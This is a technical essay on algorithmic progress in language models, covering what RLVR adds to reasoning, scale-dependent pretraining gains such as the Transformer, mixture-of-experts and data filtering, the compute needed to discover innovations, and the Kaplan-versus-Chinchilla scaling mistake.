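In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked at individual token choices instead of final scores. They ran Qwen3-4B and its RLVR-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems and compared the two models' most probable choices at each token. They sampled the token from the base model when these choices matched and used the trained model's choice when they differed, which happened about 4% of the time.

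| Method | Solved in 1 attempt (%) | Solved in 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Same, with the base model's own top choice where the two disagree | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Base model with the trained model's choice where the two disagree | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Taking 4% of the tokens from the trained model and the rest from the base model recovered about 90% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered about a third of the gain. The base model could therefore write most of a successful solution, but it needed help with a limited number of decisions along the way.

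Those decisions are hard to imitate with a simple rule. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at certain points, its score fell to 4.5%. Making the base model favour responses to which it already gave a high probability didn't help on AIME either. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that RLVR only draws out what the base model already has, because the right decisions weren't just the ones the base model already favoured, made more likely.

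The combined responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model's four percent came to roughly 250 tokens per response, and each of those 250 could change what came next. The combined responses were almost twice as long as the base model's. The method also needs the trained model to find the points of disagreement, so it doesn't show that anyone could have got the same result from the base model alone.

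With 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, and the combination solved 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't prove that training created new reasoning paths, and the combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance. The result still suggests that the trained model's choices are useful even where its own answers have become too uniform.

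Yue and colleagues are probably right that the RLVR runs they studied worked mostly with abilities the base model already had. Eliciting those abilities is still valuable, because someone who asks a model a question usually wants one good answer and has no way to pick it out from 256 attempts. There is also a lot left to elicit. In their experiments, the base model solved 69% of the new problems when given 256 attempts at each, but after training with each of six algorithms, it solved only about 24 to 28% in one attempt.

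If the base model's own attempts mostly determine how far RLVR can go, researchers can roughly estimate whether it would have worked on an older model without training that model, by sampling many answers to a set of problems and counting how often the model succeeds. Bansal and colleagues found that this success rate predicted the results of RLVR fairly well on both GSM8K and MATH. The original GPT-3 from 2020 solved 19% of the simple problems in MultiArith when Kojima and colleagues asked it to think step by step. If those successes were spread evenly across problems, about 97% of groups of 16 answers would have contained at least one, so RLVR could probably have got started on problems of that kind, though getting from there to AIME would have been much harder.

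## Pretraining methods whose gains grow with compute

Nobody has published a curve showing how the compute-equivalent gain from RLVR changes with training compute, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). Researchers know more about pretraining because they can train a series of small models, record each one's loss and fit a line. Gundlach and colleagues did this to explain an estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

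The estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for 230 language models and fitted a formula relating loss to the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. They credited the Transformer with a factor of about 7. Because gains multiply, researchers usually compare them on a logarithmic scale, on which a factor of 7 is about 20% of a factor of 22,000. The remaining 80% would have to come from a long series of other improvements.

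### Small improvements that don't add up

To find those improvements, Gundlach and colleagues built a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and put back one older component at a time. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version achieved.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block of the network | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
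| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and they don't fully multiply. The separate results for four components predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with all four older components put back, but the researchers measured only 1.33 times. They suggest that the components of each period suit one another. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than an actual Model T, so swapping the engine alone would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement method, because the 1.33 comes from fitted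 curves, while individual training runs give 2.7.

Replacing the LSTM as well brought the total gain to 7.9 at the same loss. For improvements that are hard to test on such small models, Gundlach and colleagues used rough figures from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The four gains multiply to about 76, which is 290 times too small to explain the 22,000.

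The experiments may have missed some improvements. A reader commenting on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the experiments left out, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gives about a twofold gain. One of the study's authors replied that it stops in mid-2023 and that these techniques fall outside its scope. Even so, filling a 290-fold gap would take about eight independent doublings.

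### A gap that widens

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers at 12 sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs at 16 sizes, up to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) separately for each type of model. The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and rose to 29 at a lower target loss.

Most of this growth came from the switch from LSTMs to the original Transformer. The researchers trained a Transformer with 2017-style components, and its loss fell as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version and 0.067 for the LSTM. They therefore treat the later refinements as scale-invariant, which is only roughly true. If the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the gain from those refinements would double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

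The fitted lines for the LSTM and the modern Transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOP. The 2010 Johns Hopkins model in Epoch AI's database used far more, about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and at that level the lines imply a roughly tenfold advantage for the Transformer. So although the Transformer's gain grows with scale, the architecture would probably have been useful long before anyone invented it. The crossing point may differ for other kinds of data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales.

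To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of that year. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers gives a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and text gives 3.7, and the scale-invariant improvements give 2.6. These together multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, whose gains both grow with compute, make up 88% of the total. The Transformer alone makes up 72%, compared with the 20% that Ho and colleagues gave it.

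That still leaves a factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. The rough figures for better data and tokenisation would account for most of it if those gains multiplied with all the others, but the experiments on components give some reason to doubt that they do.

Gundlach and colleagues have also halved their estimate of the total since their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, which gave it as 6,930. The share of the logarithmic gain that comes from scale-dependent changes was close to 90% in that abstract and has barely changed.

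### How far the lines can stretch

Ho, who works at Epoch AI, finds the argument for scale dependence fairly persuasive even though it undermines the usual reading of his own estimate. But he says the researchers are "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude, and he doesn't want to rely too much on one paper. He also points out that scale dependence might itself get stronger or weaker with scale, in which case lines fitted to tiny models would be misleading.

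The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. If a 2023 Transformer was 3,360 times as efficient, an LSTM would have needed about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. The largest LSTM in the experiments used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the calculation extends the LSTM's trend line by more than eight orders of magnitude.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed only the slope beyond it, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without fixing a measured point, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this test is less sensible because it also changes the predicted losses of models they had trained. In both tests, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the progress.

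The total also depends on how good the LSTMs were. The researchers used a plain single-layer design available in 2012. They found that two layers did worse at every size, and that dropout, a technique older LSTMs relied on, raised the loss of one model from 5.9 to 6.5. But they acknowledge that there is little research on scaling LSTMs, whereas people spent years learning to scale Transformers. Better settings might have made the LSTM's line steeper. For example, researchers long believed that SGD was much worse than AdamW for Transformers, until a recent study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

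Limiting all the models to passages of 128 tokens may also have favoured the LSTMs. A Transformer can look back directly at any earlier token, while an LSTM must fit everything it has read into a fixed-size summary, so longer passages would probably have increased the Transformer's advantage.

The original Transformer paper, from 2017, provides a rough check at a larger scale. Jack Sanderson and colleagues use its translation results to estimate, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, that the Transformer was 20 to 50 times as efficient as its competitors. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and beat an English-to-German system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and roughly matched an English-to-French system that had used 1.2 × 10²¹. Both competitors combined several models, though, which takes a lot of compute to improve a score.

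According to Forethought, an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' lines gave a gain of about 91 at the compute used for the first Transformers. The estimates from translation are lower, but they compare the Transformer with 2017 competitors that were better than a plain LSTM. These estimates support a large gain at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP but don't confirm the exact slope.

The 3,360 figure is within a factor of 6.5 of 22,000, but this is also weaker support than it looks, because the 22,000 is so uncertain. Ho gives a range of 1.5 to 64 times per year for his estimate, and 1.5 times per year compounds to less than 100 over 11 years. His model also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. The widening gap between 7.9 and 29 was measured, but 3,360 is a plausible figure that could easily be wrong by a factor of 10.

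### Progress relative to what?

If a gain grows with compute, you can't state a rate of algorithmic progress without saying which older method you are comparing with. In an example from Byrnes, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs was N in 2018 and 10N in 2025, an estimate like Ho's would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years, even though the algorithms stayed the same.

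Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem when they calculated the gain for one series of increasingly large modern models in two ways. Compared with LSTMs, the gain grew by 63% per year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, it stayed at 2, because the researchers had assumed that the modern models differed from ordinary Transformers only by a constant gain from using mixture-of-experts.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that Ho's method makes this mistake. Ho's data include many models from after 2018 that vary in date and compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the method should in principle estimate no progress. But the commenter added that compute and date are strongly correlated in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate.

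Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core training method, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, roughly 600 times less than GPT-2 cost to train in 2019. He suggests that this reduction might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. He chose these guesses to multiply to 600, so they show only that his view is possible.

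### Testing the same methods at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues tested several methods in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Besides sparse attention, they tried multi-query attention, which saves memory by having parts of the attention mechanism share some of their data, and FlashAttention, which does the usual calculation in an order that suits the chips. The table shows how much more efficiently each method reached a given loss:

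| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three methods helped or made no difference, and the last two did harm, though less in the larger model. FlashAttention barely changes the number of operations, but it shortened training from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. Multi-query attention is also more useful than its score suggests, because it is mainly meant to make a trained model run faster. In its original tests, it cut the time to produce each token during translation from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

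In these experiments, the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. For the smaller model, multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48. For the larger model, the same calculation gives 1.92, and the measured gain was 1.80. Gundlach and colleagues changed different components and used much smaller models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they make it hard to say in general how much multiplying gains overestimates progress.

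Two sizes can't establish a trend over many orders of magnitude. For larger scales, Sanderson and colleagues rely on published comparisons, which give gains of 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, 1.7 for rotary encoding and 1.67 for layer normalisation. The methods they classify as compute-dependent tend to have larger gains, but the estimates come from different tasks and baselines, and some measure speed instead of the number of operations.

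Sanderson and colleagues also notice that all their compute-dependent methods involve the attention mechanism, and suggest that improvements to attention may benefit most from scale. They warn that this might be a coincidence. One of their examples, the mixture-of-experts model, doesn't fit the pattern well, because it mainly changes a different part of the network.

### Mixture-of-experts models

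A Transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token uses all the parameters in every feed-forward layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces each of these layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters with little more computation per token. DeepSeek-V3 is an MoE model, so it uses only a small share of its parameters on each token.

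Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from MoE as a constant factor of at most 2. They didn't test this, because MoE models are hard to train well at small sizes, and relied instead on several earlier comparisons. Most of these found a gain of 2 or less, and the one that found a larger gain didn't match compute carefully. Byrnes would raise the figure to perhaps 3, after a commenter pointed out that DeepSeek-V3 uses a more refined design.

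Some earlier research even suggested that the gain shrinks, with Clark and colleagues predicting in 2022 that dense models would overtake MoE models beyond a certain size. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) attributes this prediction to Clark and colleagues training every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for the largest models to reach their potential. In the paper's own fits, MoE models improve faster than dense ones as the amount of text increases, with an exponent of 0.147 compared with 0.127. Holding the text fixed therefore removes an advantage that MoE models would otherwise gain at scale.

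"Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts" uses smaller and more numerous experts than usual, and lets the best expert size vary with the compute budget. From more than 100 training runs, it estimates that a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP is as good as a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, it estimates that the dense model would need more than 40 times as much.

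These figures are probably too high, at least for the largest budgets. The biggest model in the experiments had 3.7 billion parameters and used about a sixty-fourth of them on each token, so 10²⁵ FLOP is around 100,000 times the compute of their largest training run. In their formula, the loss can also fall to 0.47, while Gundlach and colleagues use a floor of 1.9 and cite other fits between about 1.7 and 2.0. The floor depends on the text and the tokeniser, but a difference this large could have a big effect on a long extrapolation.

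*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. The gain from MoE grew as each token used a smaller share of the experts, and it grew with compute for every design they tested. Their fitted formula predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its experts.

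They then tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion per token, while the dense model used all of its 6.1 billion. The MoE model ended with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, with less than a seventh of the computation. It used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than ten times the largest budget in the experiments they had based the formula on. But this comparison counts only arithmetic, and the MoE model needs almost three times as much memory for its parameters, which makes it harder to run.

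The gain from MoE grows much more slowly than the gain from replacing LSTMs. Krajewski and colleagues' figures imply that it increases by about 15% for every tenfold increase in compute, and Tian and colleagues' formula implies roughly 25% for a design like the one they tested. Gundlach and colleagues' lines imply that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM more than doubles for the same increase in the Transformer's compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that, with more experts, the best use of a fixed budget shifts towards more text and fewer active parameters. This suggests that MoE models benefit more from additional text, which is another sign that the gain from MoE grows.

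Forethought concludes that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is probably right for models trained since 2023. For the years up to 2023, a factor of 2 may be a fair estimate of the gain from the MoE designs developers had, because the studies that found much larger gains used many small experts and came later. If the gain from MoE grows with compute, progress measured against dense Transformers isn't flat either, though still much slower than progress measured against LSTMs.

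### Better data, and less need for it

None of these experiments measures the effect of better training data. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text and took their factor of 3 for data from other people's work. They cite one newer dataset whose creators report a tenfold gain, but most of the older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of 3 of each other.

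A September 2026 experiment, cited as a sign that data might matter more than model design, compared the two directly. The researchers took one published model design and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using different combinations of them. The oldest design was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo-2's. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because losses can't be fairly compared between models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0, while the same switch in model design gave 3.7.

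Multiplying the two separate gains gives a factor of 44, but the measured gain from changing both was 57% per year, or a factor of about 15 over the six years. The separate gains again overstate the combined one. The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, legal opinions and code, seemed worse than the much smaller dataset from 2019, perhaps because little of its text resembles the test questions.

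The small scale of the experiments probably also favours data over model design. Many changes to model design keep training stable in very large models or let models handle long documents, and neither benefit shows up at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers suggest that careful data selection may matter less for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from good text even when much of the data is bad.

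Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested that idea in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and discard most of it. One widely used recipe, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 1%. Mohri and colleagues applied five filters of different strictness to a random sample of 670 million tokens, then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each filtered version and on the unfiltered sample. They trained each model on its text many times over, until it stopped improving or they ran out of compute.

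For the smallest model, four of the five filters beat the unfiltered text, and it looked as though more training would never change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five filters, and it did so sooner for larger models. Unfiltered text went from the worst choice at the lowest compute budgets to the best at the highest.

Mohri and colleagues also shuffled the words within extra web pages and added those pages to the sample. This made the smallest model worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" near each other, and a large enough model can apparently use that.

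The gain from filtering may therefore shrink with scale and eventually fall below 1, though only at far more compute than real training runs use. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens. They estimate that a developer training on all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl would need about 10³⁰ FLOP before the unfiltered text worked better than text filtered with RefinedWeb, a fairly strict filter. That is around 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, and it's another long extrapolation from small models.

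The experiments also assume that the developer has a fixed supply of text and plenty of compute. A developer with only enough compute to train on a small part of the web should still pick the best part. Filtering is only one way to improve data. Ho thinks that much of the recent progress comes from text that people or other models wrote specifically for training. Ho bases this partly on the fact that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A gain that depends on more compute can't easily explain that improvement, although it may have relied on larger models to write some of the text.

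## Useful ideas that did not need large models

Researchers found many of today's pretraining methods with very little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that went into the pretraining of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models behind them. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper and added up the compute for every model that its authors had trained, side experiments included. Where the papers gave enough detail, the list also includes the speed of the hardware, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). These are some of the entries:

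| Innovation | Purpose | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Splitting text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW, 2017 | Adjusting parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| ZeRO, 2019 | Sharing the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Faster attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
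| Chinchilla scaling, 2022 | Dividing compute between parameters and text | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | Predicting several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Barnett also found that about half of these innovations would still have been possible if no research project could have used more than GPT-2's training compute. A limit of eight H100s, Nvidia chips that each run at about 1,000 TFLOP/s, would also have allowed about half. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine do the same calculation as an older method, only faster or across more chips, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result.

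Cheap discoveries in AI include the Transformer and smaller refinements such as rotary embeddings. They are the best evidence against the idea that useful AI research generally needs large models.

"About half" is generous, though, because only about 13 of the 36 innovations clearly fit under both the limit on operations and the limit on hardware. The nine that took the fewest operations pass any limit on operations, but five of them ran on more hardware than eight H100s, and one used the equivalent of about 480. The innovations that took little compute also tend to be older. Of the 15 from before 2022, 13 took less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly GPT-2's level, compared with none of the eight from 2024.

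Excluding the nine innovations that took almost no compute, the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year. Chips provided only about 1.3 times more computation per dollar each year, so research groups must also have been spending more. If the trend continues, a typical pretraining innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, almost a third of what DeepSeek used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. But training compute for frontier models has grown fivefold a year, so the experiments have been shrinking relative to the models that benefit from them.

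The totals leave out failed trials, the earlier research that each paper built on, and later work to check that an idea still helps larger models. They can also overstate the compute an idea needed, because researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to use it sparingly. A list of successes also omits any idea that works only at scale if everyone dropped it after a disappointing small test.

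The list also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out chain-of-thought prompting and RLVR, which have the best evidence of thresholds. It shows that many useful ideas don't depend on large models, but it provides no evidence about those two.

### The cost of finding an idea and the scale at which it pays

Barnett's totals estimate only the compute that researchers need to discover that an idea works. Developers may need a very different amount before the idea is worth much to them.

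All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which is less than six days at the machine's full theoretical speed. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 80,000 times as much compute. The Transformer was already useful at the scale where its inventors tested it, but it became much more valuable later. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that its advantage over the LSTM was 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. If those rough figures are close to correct, most of the Transformer's present value depends on money developers spent after its discovery.

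ZeRO is a more extreme case. Its inventors needed almost no computation to show that it worked, but it helps only developers who train a model on many chips.

If an idea cost little to discover, someone could probably have found it before large models existed, but the low cost is only weak evidence that the idea would have been worth much then.

### Two rules for dividing compute

Chinchilla scaling looks like a gain that developers could have had two years sooner. With a fixed compute budget, doubling a model's size means halving the amount of training text, and the earlier rule allocated too much of a large budget to model size.

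That rule came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that larger models learn more from each token, and concluded that developers should train very large models on relatively little text and stop well before the models finish improving. In their formula, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that both should grow roughly as C^0.5.

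The difference between the 2020 and 2022 rules is small at first but compounds as compute grows. With 1,000 times as much compute, the model would be about 155 times as large and trained on about 6.5 times as much text under the 2020 rule, while both would grow about 32 times under the 2022 rule.

Hoffmann and colleagues based their rule for choosing model size on more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. To test it, they trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each, one with 4.7 billion parameters, based on the old rule, and one with 2.8 billion, based on the new rule. The smaller model ended with a lower loss. They also trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

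Only part of that improvement came from the new rule. Chinchilla's training also used AdamW instead of an older optimiser and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. In a smaller test, those two changes alone clearly improved a model.

### Why the first rule was wrong

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then fixed one problem at a time. The table gives the exponent for the number of parameters on one of their two datasets:

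| Experiment | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Original method | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size | 0.50 |

The first problem was that Kaplan and colleagues left out of their counts the parts of the network that turn tokens into internal numbers and those numbers into predictions, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Those parts make up much more of a small model than of a large one. Leaving out the last layer understated the computation by roughly 10% for the largest models in the reproduction and 90% for the smallest.

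The second was the warm-up, the period at the start of training when parameter updates gradually get larger. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. This could be longer than the ideal length of a small model's whole training run, so small models needed extra text to complete it. As a result, the best amount of text seemed to rise only slowly as compute budgets grew, and most of the additional compute seemed best used for making models bigger.

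The third was that every model processed about half a million tokens between weight updates. At that batch size, a small model trained on the right amount of text gets only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues knew about this problem. They first measured an exponent of 0.88, then corrected for the batch size mathematically and got 0.73.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested a different cause. In the 2020 experiments, the learning rate was set to fall over about 130 billion tokens, so shorter runs ended before it had fallen much. When Porian and colleagues fixed this, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. They later got 0.50 without lowering the learning rate at all.

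Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the accounting problem without training anything. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in the size range of the 2020 study and left out the same parameters that study had. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 in the original rule. They attribute most of the error to this omission combined with the small size of the models, whereas Porian and colleagues think the warm-up also mattered a lot.

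### Could small experiments have caught it?

Pearce and Song checked their explanation by training five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. When they counted all the parameters, the exponent was 0.49. When they left out the parameters that the 2020 study had left out, the same training runs gave 0.74. The training, including a search over four learning rates, took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, hundreds of times less than the experiments in the Transformer paper.

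Results from models that small might not have persuaded anyone to change how they trained GPT-3. Porian and colleagues' experiments would have been more convincing. Their final runs took 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the search for good settings took another 2 × 10²⁰, together about 0.1% of GPT-3's training compute. None of their models was larger than the largest in the 2020 study.

Barnett estimates that Hoffmann and colleagues used 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP to find their rule, about 300 times as much. Chinchilla scaling therefore exceeds the GPT-2 limit in the list of innovations, even though researchers could have found the rule well within that limit.

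The comparison benefits from hindsight, because the 2024 researchers knew which answer they were looking for and a researcher in 2020 would have had many other settings to consider. But there were signs that the rule needed checking.

One such idea came from the 2020 paper itself, where Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their formulas conflicted. To avoid overfitting, the amount of text had to grow with training compute C as C^0.54, twice the exponent they recommended for efficient training. They expected their predictions to break down by about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and speculated that models might by then have learned everything they reliably could from text. Microsoft and Nvidia soon used almost exactly that much compute to train Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters.

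Seven months before the 2020 paper, *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) recommended a competing rule of about five tokens per parameter at any scale, so that model size and text grow in proportion. The evidence was thin, because it came from three models with 18 million to 128 million parameters and the results were compatible with any ratio from about 2 to 11. Still, Komatsuzaki counted all the parameters and was right that model size and text should grow in proportion.

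### What the mistake cost

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that makes it possible to estimate the waste. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the predicted loss is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285.

The first term is the lowest possible loss, the second is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. For Gopher, the second and third terms are 0.05 and 0.22, so the shortage of text raised the loss about four times as much as the limited size did. A model with a better balance of parameters and text could have reached the same loss with about a third of Gopher's compute.

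Epoch AI later corrected errors in how the formula was fitted, and Pearce and Song give both sets of constants. The last two columns use them to estimate how many times more compute each model took than a well-balanced model with the same loss:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Excess, original fit | Excess, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.4× | 1.6× |
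| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 3.1× | 2.0× |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 4.9× | 3.0× |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.1× | 1.0× |

Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a much larger loss, a factor of about 11 at GPT-3's compute. But it assumes developers followed the 2020 rule exactly, which would have meant training a model with about 510 billion parameters on only 100 billion tokens. OpenAI trained a much smaller model on three times as much text, and the real loss for GPT-3 was probably a factor of about 2. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge they don't know which rule many developers were using.

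Komatsuzaki's crude ratio of five tokens per parameter would have avoided much of this excess. With GPT-3's compute, it means a model with about 100 billion parameters trained on 510 billion tokens. By the same two fits, the excess would have fallen to between 1.2 and 1.5.

These estimates count only training. Gopher also needs about four times as much compute per token to run as Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, so developers who care about running costs may want an even smaller model trained for longer.

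### Sequencing or oversight?

Some of the delay was to be expected. The two rules do about equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the correct one had little value until developers started training much larger models. Larger experiments also made the correct rule easier to find. Porian and colleagues note that all three problems fade with scale, because the omitted layers become negligible, a fixed warm-up becomes short compared with the rest of training, and the exact settings matter less. Most of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had more than 500 million parameters, which probably explains how they found the right rule while misdiagnosing what was wrong with the old one.

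Text was also a limit. Under the 2022 rule, GPT-3's budget would have required about 1.1 trillion tokens, and the dataset in the 2020 study had only 23 billion. But Komatsuzaki had already argued that collecting more web text was easy compared with paying for the training, and even an increase from 300 billion to 510 billion tokens would have helped.

In the two years after GPT-3, developers seem to have overlooked a gain that was feasible and worth its cost at the time. They kept adding parameters but still trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* that DeepMind did the same with Gopher. The compute wasted on Gopher was at least 700 times what Porian and colleagues used for their experiments and tuning.

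Developers missed a useful but not enormous gain. For Gopher, it was a factor of 2 to 3 in training compute, equivalent to five to eight months of growth at a fivefold annual rate.

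## Did the industry miss these ideas, or did they arrive when they could work

The Chinchilla mistake lasted about two years, even though the industry was spending millions of dollars on single training runs and could have found the error for a tiny fraction of that. Some people who study AI expect oversights like this to be rare, and to get smaller as more money arrives. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, defended that view in late 2021 in a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They were arguing about how suddenly very powerful AI might arrive, but much of the debate was about whether a crowded field leaves large, cheap gains untaken.

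### The market argument

Christiano reasoned that a giant jump is surprising when many people are making slow, steady progress on a problem, and that many people usually work on a problem when it is worth a lot of money. Large jumps should therefore be least common where they would matter most. Christiano meant both generalisations as descriptions of what typically happens, but still put the chance of a sudden takeoff in AI at about a third.

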